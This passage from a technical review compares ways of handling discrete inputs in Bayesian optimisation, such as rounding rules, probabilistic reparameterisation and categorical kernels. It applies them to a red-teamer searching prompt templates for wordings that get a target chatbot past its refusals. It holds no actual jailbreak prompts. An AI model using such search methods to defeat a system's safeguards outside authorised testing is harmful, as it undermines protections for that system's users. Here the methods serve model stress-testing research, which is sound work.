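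Garrido-Merchán and Hernández-Lobato's definitions of rounding in the kernel and before a test treat ties differently. In the kernel, every coordinate equal to the largest in its block becomes 1, so the point (1, 1, 0) stays where it is and keeps its expected improvement of 0.234. Before a test, a coordinate becomes 1 only if it is strictly larger than all the others, so the same point would become (0, 0, 0), which has no tone. Picking the first of the tied options in both the kernel and the test removes the problem.

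Expected improvement is still difficult to maximise, because with rounding in the kernel it is constant within each region that rounds to the same prompt. In the template with ten slots of twenty options, the 200-dimensional relaxed space consists of about $10^{13}$ flat regions with jumps between them. The gradient is zero within each region and undefined at the jumps, so it doesn't give the optimiser the slope that relaxation was supposed to provide.

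According to Daulton and colleagues, Garrido-Merchán and Hernández-Lobato deal with this by approximating the gradient with *finite differences*, which means moving each coordinate a little and measuring how much the function changes. However, the change is zero unless the step crosses a boundary. At (0.1, 0.5, 0.6), the "urgent" coordinate is 0.1 higher than the "friendly" one, so raising the "friendly" coordinate by less than 0.1 makes no difference. A larger step would produce a jump, but dividing the jump by the step size does not give a useful slope.

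A gradient-based optimiser stays at its starting point if the slope there is zero. In their experiments, Daulton and colleagues choose 20 starting points from 1,024 candidates, favouring those with high acquisition values. If the gradients gave no help, the search would at best return the top prompt among 1,024 nearly random ones, out of $10^{13}$ possible prompts. That prompt may still be reasonable to test, but it is unlikely to have the highest expected improvement.

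A *straight-through estimator* restores a slope by rounding when it calculates the function but ignoring the rounding when it calculates the gradient. At (0.1, 0.5, 0.6), it uses the slope of the unrounded function at (0, 0, 1). Daulton and colleagues found this competitive in their tests, though they note that it has little theoretical support. Replacing the jumps with steep but smooth transitions also restores a slope, and BoTorch includes an approximate rounding function for this. However, smoothing gives intermediate points intermediate values again, so some of the original error may return.

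### Integer slots

The number of worked examples is an integer from 0 to 5, and the obvious way to relax it is to use the continuous interval from 0 to 5. Only points below 0.5 round to zero examples, and only points above 4.5 round to five, while each value in between has an interval of width 1. A uniformly random point therefore rounds to each end value with probability 1/10 and to each interior value with probability 1/5. With five such slots, one specific prompt with an end value in every slot is 1/32 as likely to be drawn as one specific prompt with an interior value in every slot.

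This matters most for random draws, which include the first few tests and the optimiser's starting points. A red-teamer might particularly want to test prompts with no worked examples, and this range makes them rare.

Widening the range by half a unit at each end fixes this. For a slot with values 0 to $C-1$, Daulton and colleagues list the relaxed range as $[-0.5, C-0.5)$, which gives every value an interval of width 1. BoTorch's rounding code widens the range by 0.4999 on each side when it draws initial points, presumably so that no point rounds to −1 or 6. Categories do not need this correction, because the regions that round to each option have equal volumes.

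But widening the range can make rounding after the search worse. A search that reaches the lower end of the original range stops at 0, which is a valid value, but with the wider range it can stop at −0.5. Even after a test with zero examples, a kernel with a length-scale of 1 leaves a standard deviation of 0.47 at −0.5, so the search can get stuck at this invalid point too. Rounding in the kernel avoids this because it treats −0.5 and 0 as the same input.

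Rounding can also break limits that involve several slots. Suppose a prompt may contain up to five examples in total, of three kinds. The relaxed point (1.6, 1.6, 1.6) sums to 4.8, which is allowed, but it rounds to (2, 2, 2), which sums to 6. For this reason, Meta's code for mixed inputs does not relax slots that appear in such constraints.

### Averaging over real prompts

Daulton and colleagues propose *probabilistic reparameterisation*, which keeps the continuous coordinates but treats them as probabilities instead of a blend of tones. The coordinates (0.1, 0.5, 0.4) then mean a 10% chance of a formal prompt, 50% of a friendly one and 40% of an urgent one. The search maximises the average acquisition value under these probabilities.

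For example, if the expected improvements of the three prompts are 0.02, 0.05 and 0.01, the average is

$$0.1 \times 0.02 + 0.5 \times 0.05 + 0.4 \times 0.01 = 0.031.$$

Moving probability towards "friendly" smoothly raises the average expected improvement, which reaches 0.05 when "friendly" has a probability of 1. This gives the optimiser a slope to follow, even though it uses only the expected improvement of real prompts.

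In general, let $\theta$ be the list of probabilities for all slots, $p(u \mid \theta)$ the resulting probability of prompt $u$, and $\alpha(u)$ the acquisition value of that prompt. The method maximises

$$A(\theta) = \sum_{u} p(u \mid \theta)\,\alpha(u).$$

Each slot is sampled independently, so $p(u \mid \theta)$ is the product of the probabilities of the options that make up the prompt. An integer slot needs only one number, so for a slot that sets the number of examples, a value of 2.6 means two examples with probability 0.4 and three with probability 0.6.

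Daulton and colleagues prove that maximising $A$ is equivalent to maximising $\alpha$ over the real prompts. The proof is short. Let $\alpha^*$ be the highest acquisition value of any real prompt. An average cannot exceed the largest value that goes into it, so

$$A(\theta) \le \alpha^* \quad \text{for every } \theta.$$

The search reaches $\alpha^*$ exactly when it puts all the probability on a best prompt or divides it among several prompts that tie for best, because any probability on a worse prompt would pull the average below $\alpha^*$. Every prompt drawn from a maximising distribution therefore maximises $\alpha$, so theoretical guarantees for a search that tests the true maximiser carry over to this method, provided that their other conditions hold.

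In the worked example, all three tones have an expected improvement of zero, so $A$ is zero for every choice of probabilities. If an untested prompt elsewhere has an expected improvement of 0.05, the maximum of $A$ is 0.05, and the search tests that prompt and records the score at its real location.

The sum has too many terms to calculate for a large template. Daulton and colleagues therefore draw a sample of prompts from the current distribution and average their acquisition values. They estimate the gradient from the same sample:

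$$\nabla_\theta A(\theta) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left(\alpha(u_i) - b\right)\nabla_\theta \log p(u_i \mid \theta),$$

where $u_1, \dots, u_N$ are the sampled prompts and $b$ is a running average of recent acquisition values. A step along this gradient makes prompts with above-average values more likely and the others less likely. Subtracting $b$ reduces the random error of the estimate.

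*Physics-informed Bayesian Optimization for Quantitative High-Resolution Transmission Electron Microscopy* (2026) converts continuous values to integers by random draws but skips the averaging to save computation. The proof above depends on the average, so it does not automatically apply to this shortcut. Random rounding alone would not help in the worked example, because rounding (1, 1, 0) at random gives "formal" half the time and "friendly" the other half, and the red-teamer has already tested both.

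Michael, Bartels and colleagues (2024), in *A Continuous Relaxation for Discrete Bayesian Optimization*, average the scores rather than the acquisition values. They designed their method for protein sequences, where a laboratory can make only a few hundred measurements. The averaged score has the same optima as the original, for the same reason as before. In the worked example, its value at the centre would be (0.5 + 0.4 + 0)/3 = 0.3, with no uncertainty, because all three scores are known. But a Gaussian process consistent with this averaging has to sum over all pairs of sequences, which is intractable for proteins. Michael and colleagues instead model the averaged score directly, and they acknowledge that the model's predictions need not equal the averages. Some uncertainty could therefore remain at mixtures of inputs that the laboratory has already measured.

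### What the guarantee leaves out

The equivalence establishes where the maximum of $A$ is, but an optimiser may not find it. Daulton and colleagues prove that their search converges to the best prompt as the numbers of starting points and steps both go to infinity. In practice, they use 20 starting points and at most 200 steps.

A small case shows why the starting points matter. Suppose there are four prompts, combining the tones "formal" and "urgent" with the topics "law" and "medicine". The formal law prompt has an expected improvement of 0.05 and the urgent medicine prompt 0.08. The red-teamer has already tested the other two, so theirs is zero. If $p$ is the probability of "urgent" and $q$ the probability of "medicine", then

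$$A = 0.05(1-p)(1-q) + 0.08\,pq.$$

At $p = q = 0.3$, increasing either probability alone lowers the average, and so does increasing both slightly. So the optimiser moves towards the formal law prompt and stops there, reaching 0.05 instead of 0.08. About 30% of uniformly random starting points lead to this result. Twenty starts are more than enough for four prompts, but in a template with $10^{13}$ prompts, only a tiny fraction of starting points may lead to the best prompt.

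A setting called the *temperature*, $\tau$, keeps every option's probability above zero so that the gradient formula works. The convergence proof also requires $\tau$ to shrink to zero, but Daulton and colleagues use $\tau = 0.1$, which by their formula limits the probability of either choice in a yes-or-no slot to 0.9933. This hardly matters for a few slots, but with 50, a prompt drawn from the most concentrated distribution possible would match the intended one in every slot only about 71% of the time. They add in a footnote that their proof does not strictly cover treating an integer as one number, although this worked reliably in their tests.

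The search can also start repeating tests again if the model assumes that scores are noisy, because some uncertainty then remains even at prompts that the red-teamer has tested. In the worked example, a noise variance of 0.01 gives the formal prompt an expected improvement of 0.037, so a search that finds the true maximum would choose it over an untested prompt with an expected improvement of 0.03. Zhang, John and colleagues observed such repeats with probabilistic reparameterisation, and report that an earlier study found them with rounding in the kernel. They explain that on a continuous problem, the search would test a point close to the old one and learn a little from it, whereas a purely discrete problem has no such nearby points, so the search can keep choosing the same input indefinitely.

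The proposed remedy is a very large penalty on every input already tested. This makes sense if the target model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, but repeating a prompt can be informative if the answers vary. The penalty would not help when rounding happens after the search, because the point the search keeps selecting, (1, 1, 0), is not one of the tested inputs.

The guarantee applies to whatever acquisition function the model produces. If the kernel treats a doctor as equally similar to a lawyer and a physician, probabilistic reparameterisation will maximise an expected improvement based on that mistake. It does make the mistake easier to correct, because it evaluates only real prompts and so can use kernels defined only for them, such as those that only check whether slots match. Zhang, John and colleagues found that the choice of kernel could matter more than the choice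 of method. Rounding in the kernel did better than probabilistic reparameterisation when rounding used a carefully chosen kernel and reparameterisation used a generic one, but it did worse when both used the same kernel.

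## Experiments comparing ways of rounding

The worked examples show that rounding can waste tests, but not how many it wastes in a typical search. Measuring this requires running the different rounding rules on the same problems with the same query budget. The experiments that do this come from machine learning, engineering and chemistry, and most mix discrete and continuous inputs.

### Rounding at evaluation against rounding in the kernel

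Garrido-Merchán and Hernández-Lobato compared their proposed method, rounding in the kernel, with rounding at evaluation. They also ran two methods that handle categories directly, without a Gaussian process. SMAC predicts scores with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. TPE (Tree-structured Parzen Estimator) favours options that it estimates are more common among the good results than among the rest.

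Their first test functions were random draws from a Gaussian process, with two or four inputs, half of them continuous. Integer inputs had five possible values. Categorical inputs had five options in the two-input functions and three in the four-input ones. There were 100 functions of each kind, with and without noise, and each method had 50 tests per function. Rounding in the kernel clearly beat the other three methods, and it did even better with four inputs than with two. TPE beat rounding at evaluation on the noisy two-input functions.

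Garrido-Merchán and Hernández-Lobato acknowledge that test functions drawn from a Gaussian process favour methods that use a Gaussian process. Such functions also favour rounding in the kernel over rounding at evaluation, because only rounding in the kernel models the flat regions and jumps that rounding creates.

The measure of success in these first experiments also differs from a red-teamer's. After each test, the Gaussian process methods recommended the input with the best predicted score, which the search might not have tested. The error was the gap between that input's true score and the optimum, so a method with a poor model could have a large error even if it had already tested an excellent input.

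Two practical tasks avoid both problems, because their scores come from real systems and the measure is the best result observed. The first task was to tune an ensemble of decision trees that classifies handwritten digits, using 125 tests. The settings were the learning rate, the maximum tree depth (1 to 6) and the minimum number of samples for splitting a branch (2 to 6). The second task was to tune a neural network on a larger set of digits, using 150 tests. The settings were the learning rate, the activation function (one of four) and the number of hidden layers (one to three).

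Rounding in the kernel beat rounding at evaluation and SMAC on both tasks. But on the neural network, TPE beat rounding at evaluation and finished only slightly behind rounding in the kernel. Garrido-Merchán and Hernández-Lobato suggest that the Gaussian process may have been a poor fit for this task. Their 2020 journal version also concludes that their approach beats standard Bayesian optimisation with Gaussian processes.

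These search spaces are small. The ensemble has 6 × 5 = 30 discrete combinations and the network has 4 × 3 = 12, so the software could have rated each one separately, optimising only the learning rate. Rounding in the kernel creates flat regions, but they do little harm in such a small space because a few dozen starting points can cover them all.

Garrido-Merchán and Hernández-Lobato did not benchmark rounding after the search. They only illustrate it, on a single integer input.

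### Rounding after the search in larger spaces

Daulton and colleagues did benchmark that rule, under the name "continuous relaxation". They compared it with rounding in the kernel and with their own method, probabilistic reparameterisation, on three synthetic and five applied problems, with 20 repetitions of each. The problems differ enormously in size:

| Problem | Discrete inputs | Discrete combinations |
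|---|---|---|
| Chemical synthesis | 3 categorical, with 4, 12 and 4 options | 192 |
| Ackley (synthetic) | 10 yes-or-no | 1,024 |
| Oil sorbent | 5 ordered, with 4 or 5 values | 2,000 |
| Rosenbrock (synthetic) | 6 ordered, with 4 values | 4,096 |
| Mixed Int F1 (synthetic) | 2 yes-or-no and 6 ordered, with 3 to 7 values | 44,100 |
| Welded beam | 1 yes-or-no, 1 categorical with 4 options, 4 ordered | over 370 million |
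| Cellular network | 15 ordered, with 6 values | 4.7 × 10¹¹ |
| Feature selection | 50 yes-or-no | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |

All except the welded beam problem also have continuous inputs.

Probabilistic reparameterisation had the best results on every problem except Mixed Int F1, where a method called HyBO did about as well. This summary slightly favours probabilistic reparameterisation, because it counts the better of its two versions. The second version adds a *trust region*, which limits the search to an area around the best input so far.

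Daulton and colleagues also tested the maximisation step separately, on the Rosenbrock problem, because the final results cannot show whether a method wins by maximising the acquisition function better. In their example where rounding keeps 86% of the best expected improvement, the loss is for a single step, and a search might make up for it later. In the separate test, each method had 20 starting points, and they recorded the expected improvement of the real input it finally chose. Probabilistic reparameterisation found higher values than plain relaxation or rounding in the kernel, and its results varied much less between repetitions.

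On problems small enough to rate every discrete combination, probabilistic reparameterisation did about as well as rating them all and took less time, so it seems to lose little from imperfect maximisation there. But it needs a lot of computation, which could make the comparison with the other methods unfair. Daulton and colleagues checked this by giving the other methods 64 starting points instead of 20 and using fewer samples for their own. Their method still improved quickly by comparison.

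Daulton and colleagues say that rounding in the kernel improves on plain relaxation in small search spaces but becomes hard to optimise in larger ones. If the 1,024 candidates for the method's starting points were random, each of the 192 chemical combinations would have only about a 0.5% chance of being missed. In the feature selection problem, the same number of random candidates would cover only about one combination in $10^{12}$.

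### Separating the kernel from the rounding rule

For categorical inputs, Daulton and colleagues gave probabilistic reparameterisation and rounding in the kernel a categorical kernel, which depends only on whether options match. Plain relaxation cannot use such a kernel because it needs similarities for points between the options, so they gave it one-hot encoding with a Matérn kernel, which resembles the squared-exponential kernel but allows rougher functions. If plain relaxation does badly on a problem with categories, either the rounding or the kernel could therefore be responsible.

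This affects only the welded beam and chemical synthesis problems. The other six have no categorical inputs with more than two options, so the categorical kernel isn't used for them. Their results are better evidence that rounding after the search does harm.

The chemical problem has a further bias. Its scores come from a Gaussian process that Daulton and colleagues fitted to laboratory data, using the same kernel as their optimisation methods. Of the three rules, only plain relaxation used a different kernel from the one that produced the scores.

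In an appendix, Daulton and colleagues ran probabilistic reparameterisation on these two problems with several kernels, including the one-hot Matérn kernel, to show that the method works with any kernel. They draw no conclusion about which kernel best describes the real chemistry, because the simulated reaction already has a kernel built in.

In another appendix, they kept the model from rounding in the kernel but replaced the finite differences in its optimiser with the straight-through estimator. This version was fast but did slightly worse than probabilistic reparameterisation on several problems. Within trust regions, probabilistic reparameterisation was the best optimiser on six of seven problems, but the straight-through version often did well too. This suggests that much of the weakness of rounding in the kernel comes from the finite differences rather than the model.

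For a red-teamer, the main gap in this evidence concerns one-hot encoding. Tones and topics are categories with more than two options, and the only tests of rounding after the search on such inputs come from the two problems with the kernel confound. Garrido-Merchán and Hernández-Lobato tested categorical inputs with comparable kernels, but their baseline was rounding at evaluation. Neither paper compares rounding after the search with rounding at evaluation.

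The feature selection problem may be the closest to a prompt template. Its 50 yes-or-no inputs decide which features a classifier uses, much as a template could have 50 optional phrases that a red-teamer includes or leaves out. Each choice needs only one coordinate, so one-hot encoding is unnecessary, but the relaxed search can still propose a value such as 0.5, which neither includes the phrase nor leaves it out.

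### A comparison with matched kernels

Zhang, John and colleagues compared rounding in the kernel and probabilistic reparameterisation with the same kernel. They used a synthetic function with two to six inputs and gave each search between 40 and 280 tests, depending on the number of inputs. Ten variants of the function had only continuous and integer inputs, with 11 possible values for each integer input. The researchers ran each method from ten sets of starting points. A run succeeded if it found the optimum's exact integer values and came close enough to its continuous values and score. A method's overall score was its success rate divided by the average number of steps its successful runs needed.

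They then ranked 19 configurations on each variant, with 1 as the best. The table gives the mean ranks for the loosest definition of success. The confidence bound is an acquisition function that combines the predicted score with a multiple of the uncertainty.

| Method | Kernel | Mean rank with expected improvement | Mean rank with confidence bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic reparameterisation | Tuned | 2.70 | 3.90 |
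| Rounding in the kernel | Tuned | 6.20 | 9.10 |
| Probabilistic reparameterisation | Daulton and colleagues' | 13.90 | 13.60 |

A fixed sequence of evenly spread points, which ignores all scores, had a mean rank of 18.90.

The first two rows are the fairest test of the two methods. With the same kernel and data, both give every real input the same predicted score and uncertainty. The gap must therefore come mainly from how well each method finds the input with the highest acquisition value. The same method did better under the two stricter definitions of success. But ranks do not show how many fewer tests the better method needs, and this comparison covers only integers, not categories.

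The gap between the two kernels is larger, but it is less certain to hold on other problems. Zhang, John and colleagues chose the tuned kernel by its performance on variants of this function, which gave it an advantage on this one. On the chemical problem, the two kernels gave similar results.

Better maximisation does not help if the model predicts the scores very badly. Zhang, John and colleagues also built two functions with large flat areas and sudden steps. On both, probabilistic reparameterisation improved faster at first, but then kept testing almost identical continuous values, and the fixed sequence eventually overtook it. They then changed the method so that whenever a test fell very close to an earlier one, the next test was at the point of greatest uncertainty. With this change, it beat both the fixed sequence and a random forest.

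### Evidence that continuous models can work anyway

Relaxation does better in some broader benchmarks. In *Continuous surrogate-based optimization algorithms are well-suited for expensive discrete problems*, Karlsson, Bliek and colleagues (2020) found continuous models competitive with leading methods designed for discrete inputs on a set of high-dimensional discrete problems, including one real application. They challenge the view that continuous models do badly because they ignore discrete structure, for instance by rounding their solutions to integers.

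*EXPObench* (2021), a library of expensive optimisation problems from practical applications, supports the same conclusion. In its comparisons, the choice between a continuous and a discrete model mattered less than how long each test took and how the algorithm explored the search space.

This is consistent with the experiments above, because the studies compare different things. Karlsson and colleagues compared whole algorithms, which differ in their models and in how they explore. A good continuous model can lose some performance to rounding and still beat a discrete model that predicts badly or explores too little. On the six unconfounded problems, Daulton and colleagues changed the treatment of discrete inputs and kept the kernel the same. Rounding can therefore make a search worse and still matter less than other design choices.

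### From benchmarks to prompts

These benchmarks measure how close a search gets to the single best input, often on a logarithmic scale, where cutting the error from 0.1 to 0.01 counts as much as cutting it from 1 to 0.1. Suppose the worst possible prompt scores 1 and the threshold for failure is 0.5. If one search finds a prompt that scores 0.90 and another finds one that scores 0.99, the second search's error is ten times smaller, but both have found a failure.

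The same measure can hide a problem that matters more to red-teamers. A search that finds the best input early and then repeats it until the budget runs out gets a perfect score on these benchmarks, but it gives a red-teamer who wanted many different failures only one.

Such repeats are probably more common with prompts than in most of these experiments, because a prompt template may have no continuous inputs. Zhang, John and colleagues saw repeats in fully discrete problems even when they set the model's initial noise level to only 0.001. They suspect that Daulton and colleagues did not see repeats because Daulton's problems all had a continuous input and used a noise setting of only $10^{-6}$. The first reason does not hold for the welded beam problem, which has no continuous input, but the second could still apply. A red-teamer whose target model gives varying answers would need a higher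 noise setting, and so should expect more repeats.

Red-teaming scores may also have flat areas and steps. If a chatbot refuses most prompts, the judge may give all the refused prompts the same low score and give high scores only when a particular wording gets past the refusal. The results on the stepped functions suggest that a search should then include some tests that do not follow the surrogate model's predictions, however it handles rounding.

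The number of options per slot limits the comparison further. The largest discrete input in the experiments by Garrido-Merchán and Hernández-Lobato, Daulton and colleagues, and Zhang, John and colleagues has 12 options, which is similar to a slot for tone or topic but far fewer than a token position with 50,000 options.

Rounding may matter less in that case. With a budget of 20,000 queries, at least 30,000 tokens would never appear in a given position. One-hot encoding with one length-scale per position leads to the same prediction for all of these tokens if the rest of the prompt stays fixed. Rounding to one of them instead of another therefore doesn't reduce expected improvement, even if only one of the two would make the target model fail.

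## Experiments comparing ways of encoding categories

One-hot encoding cannot represent two separate groups of similar words. This matters in red-teaming only if real scores follow such patterns and failing to model them makes the search worse. The evidence on how well different kernels predict scores is good, but the evidence on search performance is more limited, and some of it comes from benchmarks that happen to suit certain encodings.

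### How well each kernel predicts

Carpintero Perez and colleagues compared 23 models on 42 variants of standard test functions, most of them from engineering. The models included one-hot encoding with a length-scale per category, compound symmetry, latent variables in a plane, nested kernels and several *hypersphere kernels*, which fit a similarity for every pair of options by placing the options on a high-dimensional sphere. The functions had one or two categorical inputs with 3 to 24 options, plus at least one continuous input. The researchers trained each model on 3 to 15 scores per option, or per combination of options if there were two categorical inputs, and repeated this with 50 different training sets.

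They measured the error relative to the spread of the true scores $y_i$ around their mean $\bar{y}$:

$$\text{relative error} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}},$$

where $\hat{y}_i$ is the prediction for test input $i$. Perfect predictions give 0, and predicting the mean every time gives 1.

Three of the functions have known groups of similar options. In one, the options are twelve beam shapes, in three groups according to how they are filled. On these functions, nested kernels given the groups clearly beat everything else. Latent variables also did well, while one-hot encoding and compound symmetry predicted poorly on two of the three.

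A red-teamer would rarely know the groups. Clustering the beam shapes by the mean and standard deviation of their scores recovered the true groups once there were nine scores per shape. At that rate, a single slot with twelve options would need 108 tests. With 15 scores per shape, a nested kernel had a relative error of 0.002 in one run, whether it used the true groups or the estimated ones. The error was 0.017 when the groups came from clustering the latent variables.

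On the functions without known groups, the ranking depended on how long the software spent fitting each kernel. Under the default limits of a standard optimiser, nested kernels with estimated groups predicted best. With much looser limits, the hypersphere kernels, which have many more parameters, became very competitive. In one example with 13 options and 78 training scores, fitting a hypersphere kernel from 96 starting points took 842 seconds under the default limits and 9,620 seconds under the looser ones. At those speeds, a red-teamer who refitted the model after each of 100 tests would spend about 23 hours on fitting under the default limits, or about 11 days under the looser ones.

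One-hot encoding and compound symmetry were quick to fit but predicted worst overall. Carpintero Perez and colleagues advise against both when good predictions are needed, although they suggest compound symmetry if computing time is very short. They also found that merging two categorical inputs into one, with an option for every combination, tended to make predictions worse. A red-teamer should therefore probably keep tone and topic as separate slots instead of combining them into one slot with twelve options.

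The gap between kernels may be smaller for prompts, because words may not have a natural order. The categories in the engineering functions are numbers, such as a current gain of 50, 100, 150, 200, 250 or 300 in an electronic circuit, which favours latent variables and nested kernels. The training sets also contain every option at least three times, whereas a search with few queries may never try some options.

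More importantly, this study measures prediction accuracy rather than search performance. The relative error counts all test inputs equally, but a search needs good predictions mainly where scores are high. It also leaves out the model's uncertainty, which expected improvement depends on.

### From prediction to search

Dreczkowski, Grosnit and Bou-Ammar, in *Framework and Benchmarks for Combinatorial and Mixed-variable Bayesian Optimization*, tested how closely a kernel's ability to predict scores is related to its performance in search. They fitted models with five different kernels to the first 150 inputs and scores from a run of a genetic algorithm, then calculated the probability each model assigned to the last 50 scores. They ranked the kernels by this probability and by the results of Bayesian optimisation with each one.

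The correlation between the two rankings was always positive, but it ranged from 0.27 to 0.70 depending on how the search maximised its acquisition function. Prediction quality therefore accounts for between 7% and 49% of the variation in search ranks (the squared correlations). The correlation was weakest when the search only made local improvements and strongest when it used a genetic algorithm. This makes sense, because a good model of the whole space is of limited use to an optimiser that explores only a small part of it.

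Ru and colleagues compared search results directly. Their method, CoCaBO, chooses categories with *multi-armed bandits*, algorithms that learn by trial which of several options tends to score well. Each slot has its own bandit, and after each test all the bandits receive the same score. The Gaussian process then chooses the continuous inputs to go with the chosen categories. They compared CoCaBO with SMAC, TPE, a method that fits a separate Gaussian process to every combination of categories, and ordinary Bayesian optimisation on relaxed one-hot inputs.

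The problems had between 8 and about 1.4 million combinations of categories. Three were practical tasks: tuning boosted decision trees (8 combinations and 5 continuous inputs), tuning a support vector machine (16 combinations and 3 continuous inputs) and designing a neural network (243 combinations and 22 continuous inputs). CoCaBO had 24 random initial tests and 200 further ones, and beat the other methods on almost every problem.

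On the synthetic problems, Ru and colleagues also compared the predictions of the two Gaussian processes. They trained each on 250 scores and calculated the log-likelihood of another 100, where a higher value is better:

| Problem | Combinations of categories | CoCaBO's kernel (standard error) | One-hot encoding (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Func-2C | 15 | 115 (14) | 12 (11) |
| Func-3C | 60 | 167 (7) | −81 (5) |
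| Ackley-2C | 289 | −69 (9) | −60 (6) |
| Ackley-3C | 4,913 | −75 (3) | −107 (24) |
| Ackley-4C | 83,521 | −92 (6) | −102 (8) |
| Ackley-5C | 1,419,857 | −114 (8) | −120 (10) |

Ru and colleagues conclude that the advantage of CoCaBO's kernel over one-hot encoding grows with the number of categorical inputs. That holds for the first two problems, but not for the four Ackley problems, where one-hot encoding is slightly ahead with two categorical inputs and the kernel's lead is largest with three, then shrinks. Even the lead with three is uncertain, because one-hot encoding has a standard error of 24 there.

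The difference may come from how the functions are built. In Func-2C and Func-3C, the categories control a weighted sum of three standard functions. CoCaBO's kernel averages over slots, which amounts to assuming that each slot contributes separately to the score. This assumption works well for sums but could be wrong for prompts.

Suppose a template has two tones and two topics, and a red-teamer has tested three of the four prompts without noise. Formal law, urgent law and formal medicine all scored 0. If every score is a tone effect plus a topic effect, the fourth score must be

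$$f(\text{urgent, medicine}) = f(\text{urgent, law}) + f(\text{formal, medicine}) - f(\text{formal, law}) = 0.$$

CoCaBO's categorical kernel therefore predicts 0 with no uncertainty for the untested prompt, so the prompt's expected improvement is zero. If the target model fails only when an urgent tone and a medical question occur together, expected improvement gives no reason to test that combination. One-hot encoding does better here than the kernel designed for categories. A squared-exponential kernel on one-hot inputs with a length-scale of 1 also predicts 0, but with a standard deviation of 0.86, so the prompt's expected improvement is above zero and it is still worth testing.

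CoCaBO's better search results could come from its kernel, its use of bandits to pick categories, or the fact that it doesn't relax them, since it differs from the one-hot baseline in all three. The bandits are probably not the reason. When Dreczkowski and colleagues used them in other combinations on problems with continuous and discrete inputs, the bandits did significantly worse than the three alternatives. One of the two best new combinations kept CoCaBO's kernel but replaced the bandits with a genetic algorithm and added a trust region. The bandits also pick categories using only past scores, so in a template with only categorical slots, the Gaussian process would have no effect on which inputs are chosen.

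### When the benchmark's answer suits the encoding

A kernel that depends only on Hamming distance gives the same similarities however the options are numbered, so shuffling the list of tones should not affect the search. Papenmeier, Nardi and Poloczek (2023), in *Bounce*, checked whether this was true of existing methods. They moved the best input in seven established benchmarks to a random place by swapping the two values of each yes-or-no variable with probability 0.5 and shuffling the options of each categorical variable. This relabels the problem without making it harder. They then ran each method on the original and relabelled versions, usually with 200 tests.

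COMBO got worse on one benchmark, and a newer method, BODi, got worse on five. Papenmeier and colleagues had an interest in finding such weaknesses because they were introducing a competing method, Bounce, but they tested Bounce with the same changes and traced the problems to specific causes.

COMBO failed on a pest control problem, where the search chooses one of five actions at each of 25 stations. The best known input has action 5 at every station except the last, which has action 1. COMBO did well on the original problem, but with shuffled actions it did about as well as random search. COMBO's published description links every action to every other, but the code for this problem linked them in a chain, 1–2–3–4–5, as if they had an order. In both versions of the problem, COMBO chose actions 1 and 5 far more often than the rest.

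The chain may explain this preference. An option at the end has only one neighbour, so less heat flows away from it in the diffusion kernel. With a diffusion time of 0.5, the kernel gives the two end options a prior variance of 0.67 and the middle one 0.47. Greater uncertainty raises expected improvement, which pushes the search towards the ends of the chain, where the answer to the original problem happened to be.

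BODi encodes an input by its Hamming distances to 128 reference inputs, called a *dictionary*. To create a reference input for a problem with yes-or-no choices, it draws a probability between 0 and 1 at random and then sets each choice to 1 with that probability. Values near 0 or 1 produce reference inputs that are all zeros or all ones surprisingly often. For $D$ choices, Papenmeier and colleagues calculate the chance that a dictionary of $m$ reference inputs contains at least one of these as

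$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2}{D+1}\right)^m.$$

With 60 choices and 128 reference inputs, this is 98.6%, while the chance that the dictionary contains a typical random input is below one in $10^{16}$. One of the benchmarks has 60 choices, and its best input is all zeros.

Another of the benchmarks, a version of the Ackley function, shows how much this can help. It has three continuous inputs and 50 binary ones, and the binary inputs affect its score only through how many of them are 1. That number is the distance to the all-zero reference input, so a single coordinate of BODi's encoding captures everything about the 50 binary inputs that affects the score. The all-ones reference input works equally well, and by the formula above a dictionary includes at least one of the two 99.4% of the time. After the relabelling, the score depends on the distance to a random input that is almost certainly not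 in the dictionary, so the model has to combine many coordinates to recover that distance.

On the pest control problem, BODi seems to have benefited from a rounding error. To build a reference input, its code draws a proportion for each of the five actions, multiplies it by 25, rounds down, and gives any leftover places to action 5. For example, proportions of 0.23, 0.17, 0.21, 0.19 and 0.20 correspond to 5.75, 4.25, 5.25, 4.75 and 5 places. Rounding down the first four gives 5, 4, 5 and 4, so action 5 gets seven places instead of five. On average, action 5 fills 28% of the places and each of the others 18%. Papenmeier and colleagues think this is why BODi did better on the original problem, where action 5 is nearly always the right answer.

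They also added such a bias on purpose by removing the step in which Bounce normally shuffles labels internally. Bounce then beat BODi and the other methods on the original benchmarks. A good result on those benchmarks may therefore be weak evidence of how well a method would do on a new problem. Doumont and colleagues later confirmed that some methods depend on where the best input lies, and found that diffusion kernels in which every option is linked to every other do not.

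The same danger exists in red-teaming if a template lists its options in a meaningful order, such as from mildest to most provocative. An encoding that favours the last option would then seem good at finding failures. If the template is small enough to score completely, a red-teamer can check for this by shuffling the options and repeating the search on the stored scores, which needs no further queries.

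One-hot encoding with a shared length-scale passes this test even with relaxation, unless the rounding rule breaks ties by picking the first option. The search in the earlier example kept repeating the formal prompt, but it would have repeated the friendly one if "friendly" had been listed first.

### Which component matters most

A search combines several components, so comparing whole methods does not show which component makes the difference. Dreczkowski and colleagues built software with interchangeable components and tested 48 combinations on six purely discrete problems and 24 on four problems that also had continuous inputs. They varied the surrogate model, the optimiser that maximises the acquisition function, and whether there was a trust region. Each search ran 200 tests, the first 20 chosen at random. None of the optimisers relaxed the categories, so the experiments did not test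 rounding. They also did not compare acquisition functions, although the software offers several.

On the purely discrete problems, the choice of surrogate model mattered most. Judging roughly by the scales of the plots, average ranks differed by about ten places out of 48 between surrogate models, compared with about five between searches with and without a trust region and about four between optimisers. But the significant differences between surrogates all involved linear regression or COMBO's diffusion kernel. The other four surrogates, including the kernels of CoCaBO and BODi, did not differ significantly from each other.

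The diffusion kernel's poor result cannot be due to how it encodes categories. One of the four better surrogates uses the kernel from a method called Casmopolitan, and Doumont and colleagues prove that this is the same kernel in a different form. They say the equivalence was not visible in earlier benchmarks because the methods also differed in their assumptions about the kernel's parameters, in their optimisers and sometimes in their code. In this benchmark, the diffusion surrogate averaged ten models with different parameter values. Linear regression's low rank may partly reflect its acquisition function. The software could only combine linear regression with Thompson sampling, which draws one possible function from the model and tests the best input for that function.

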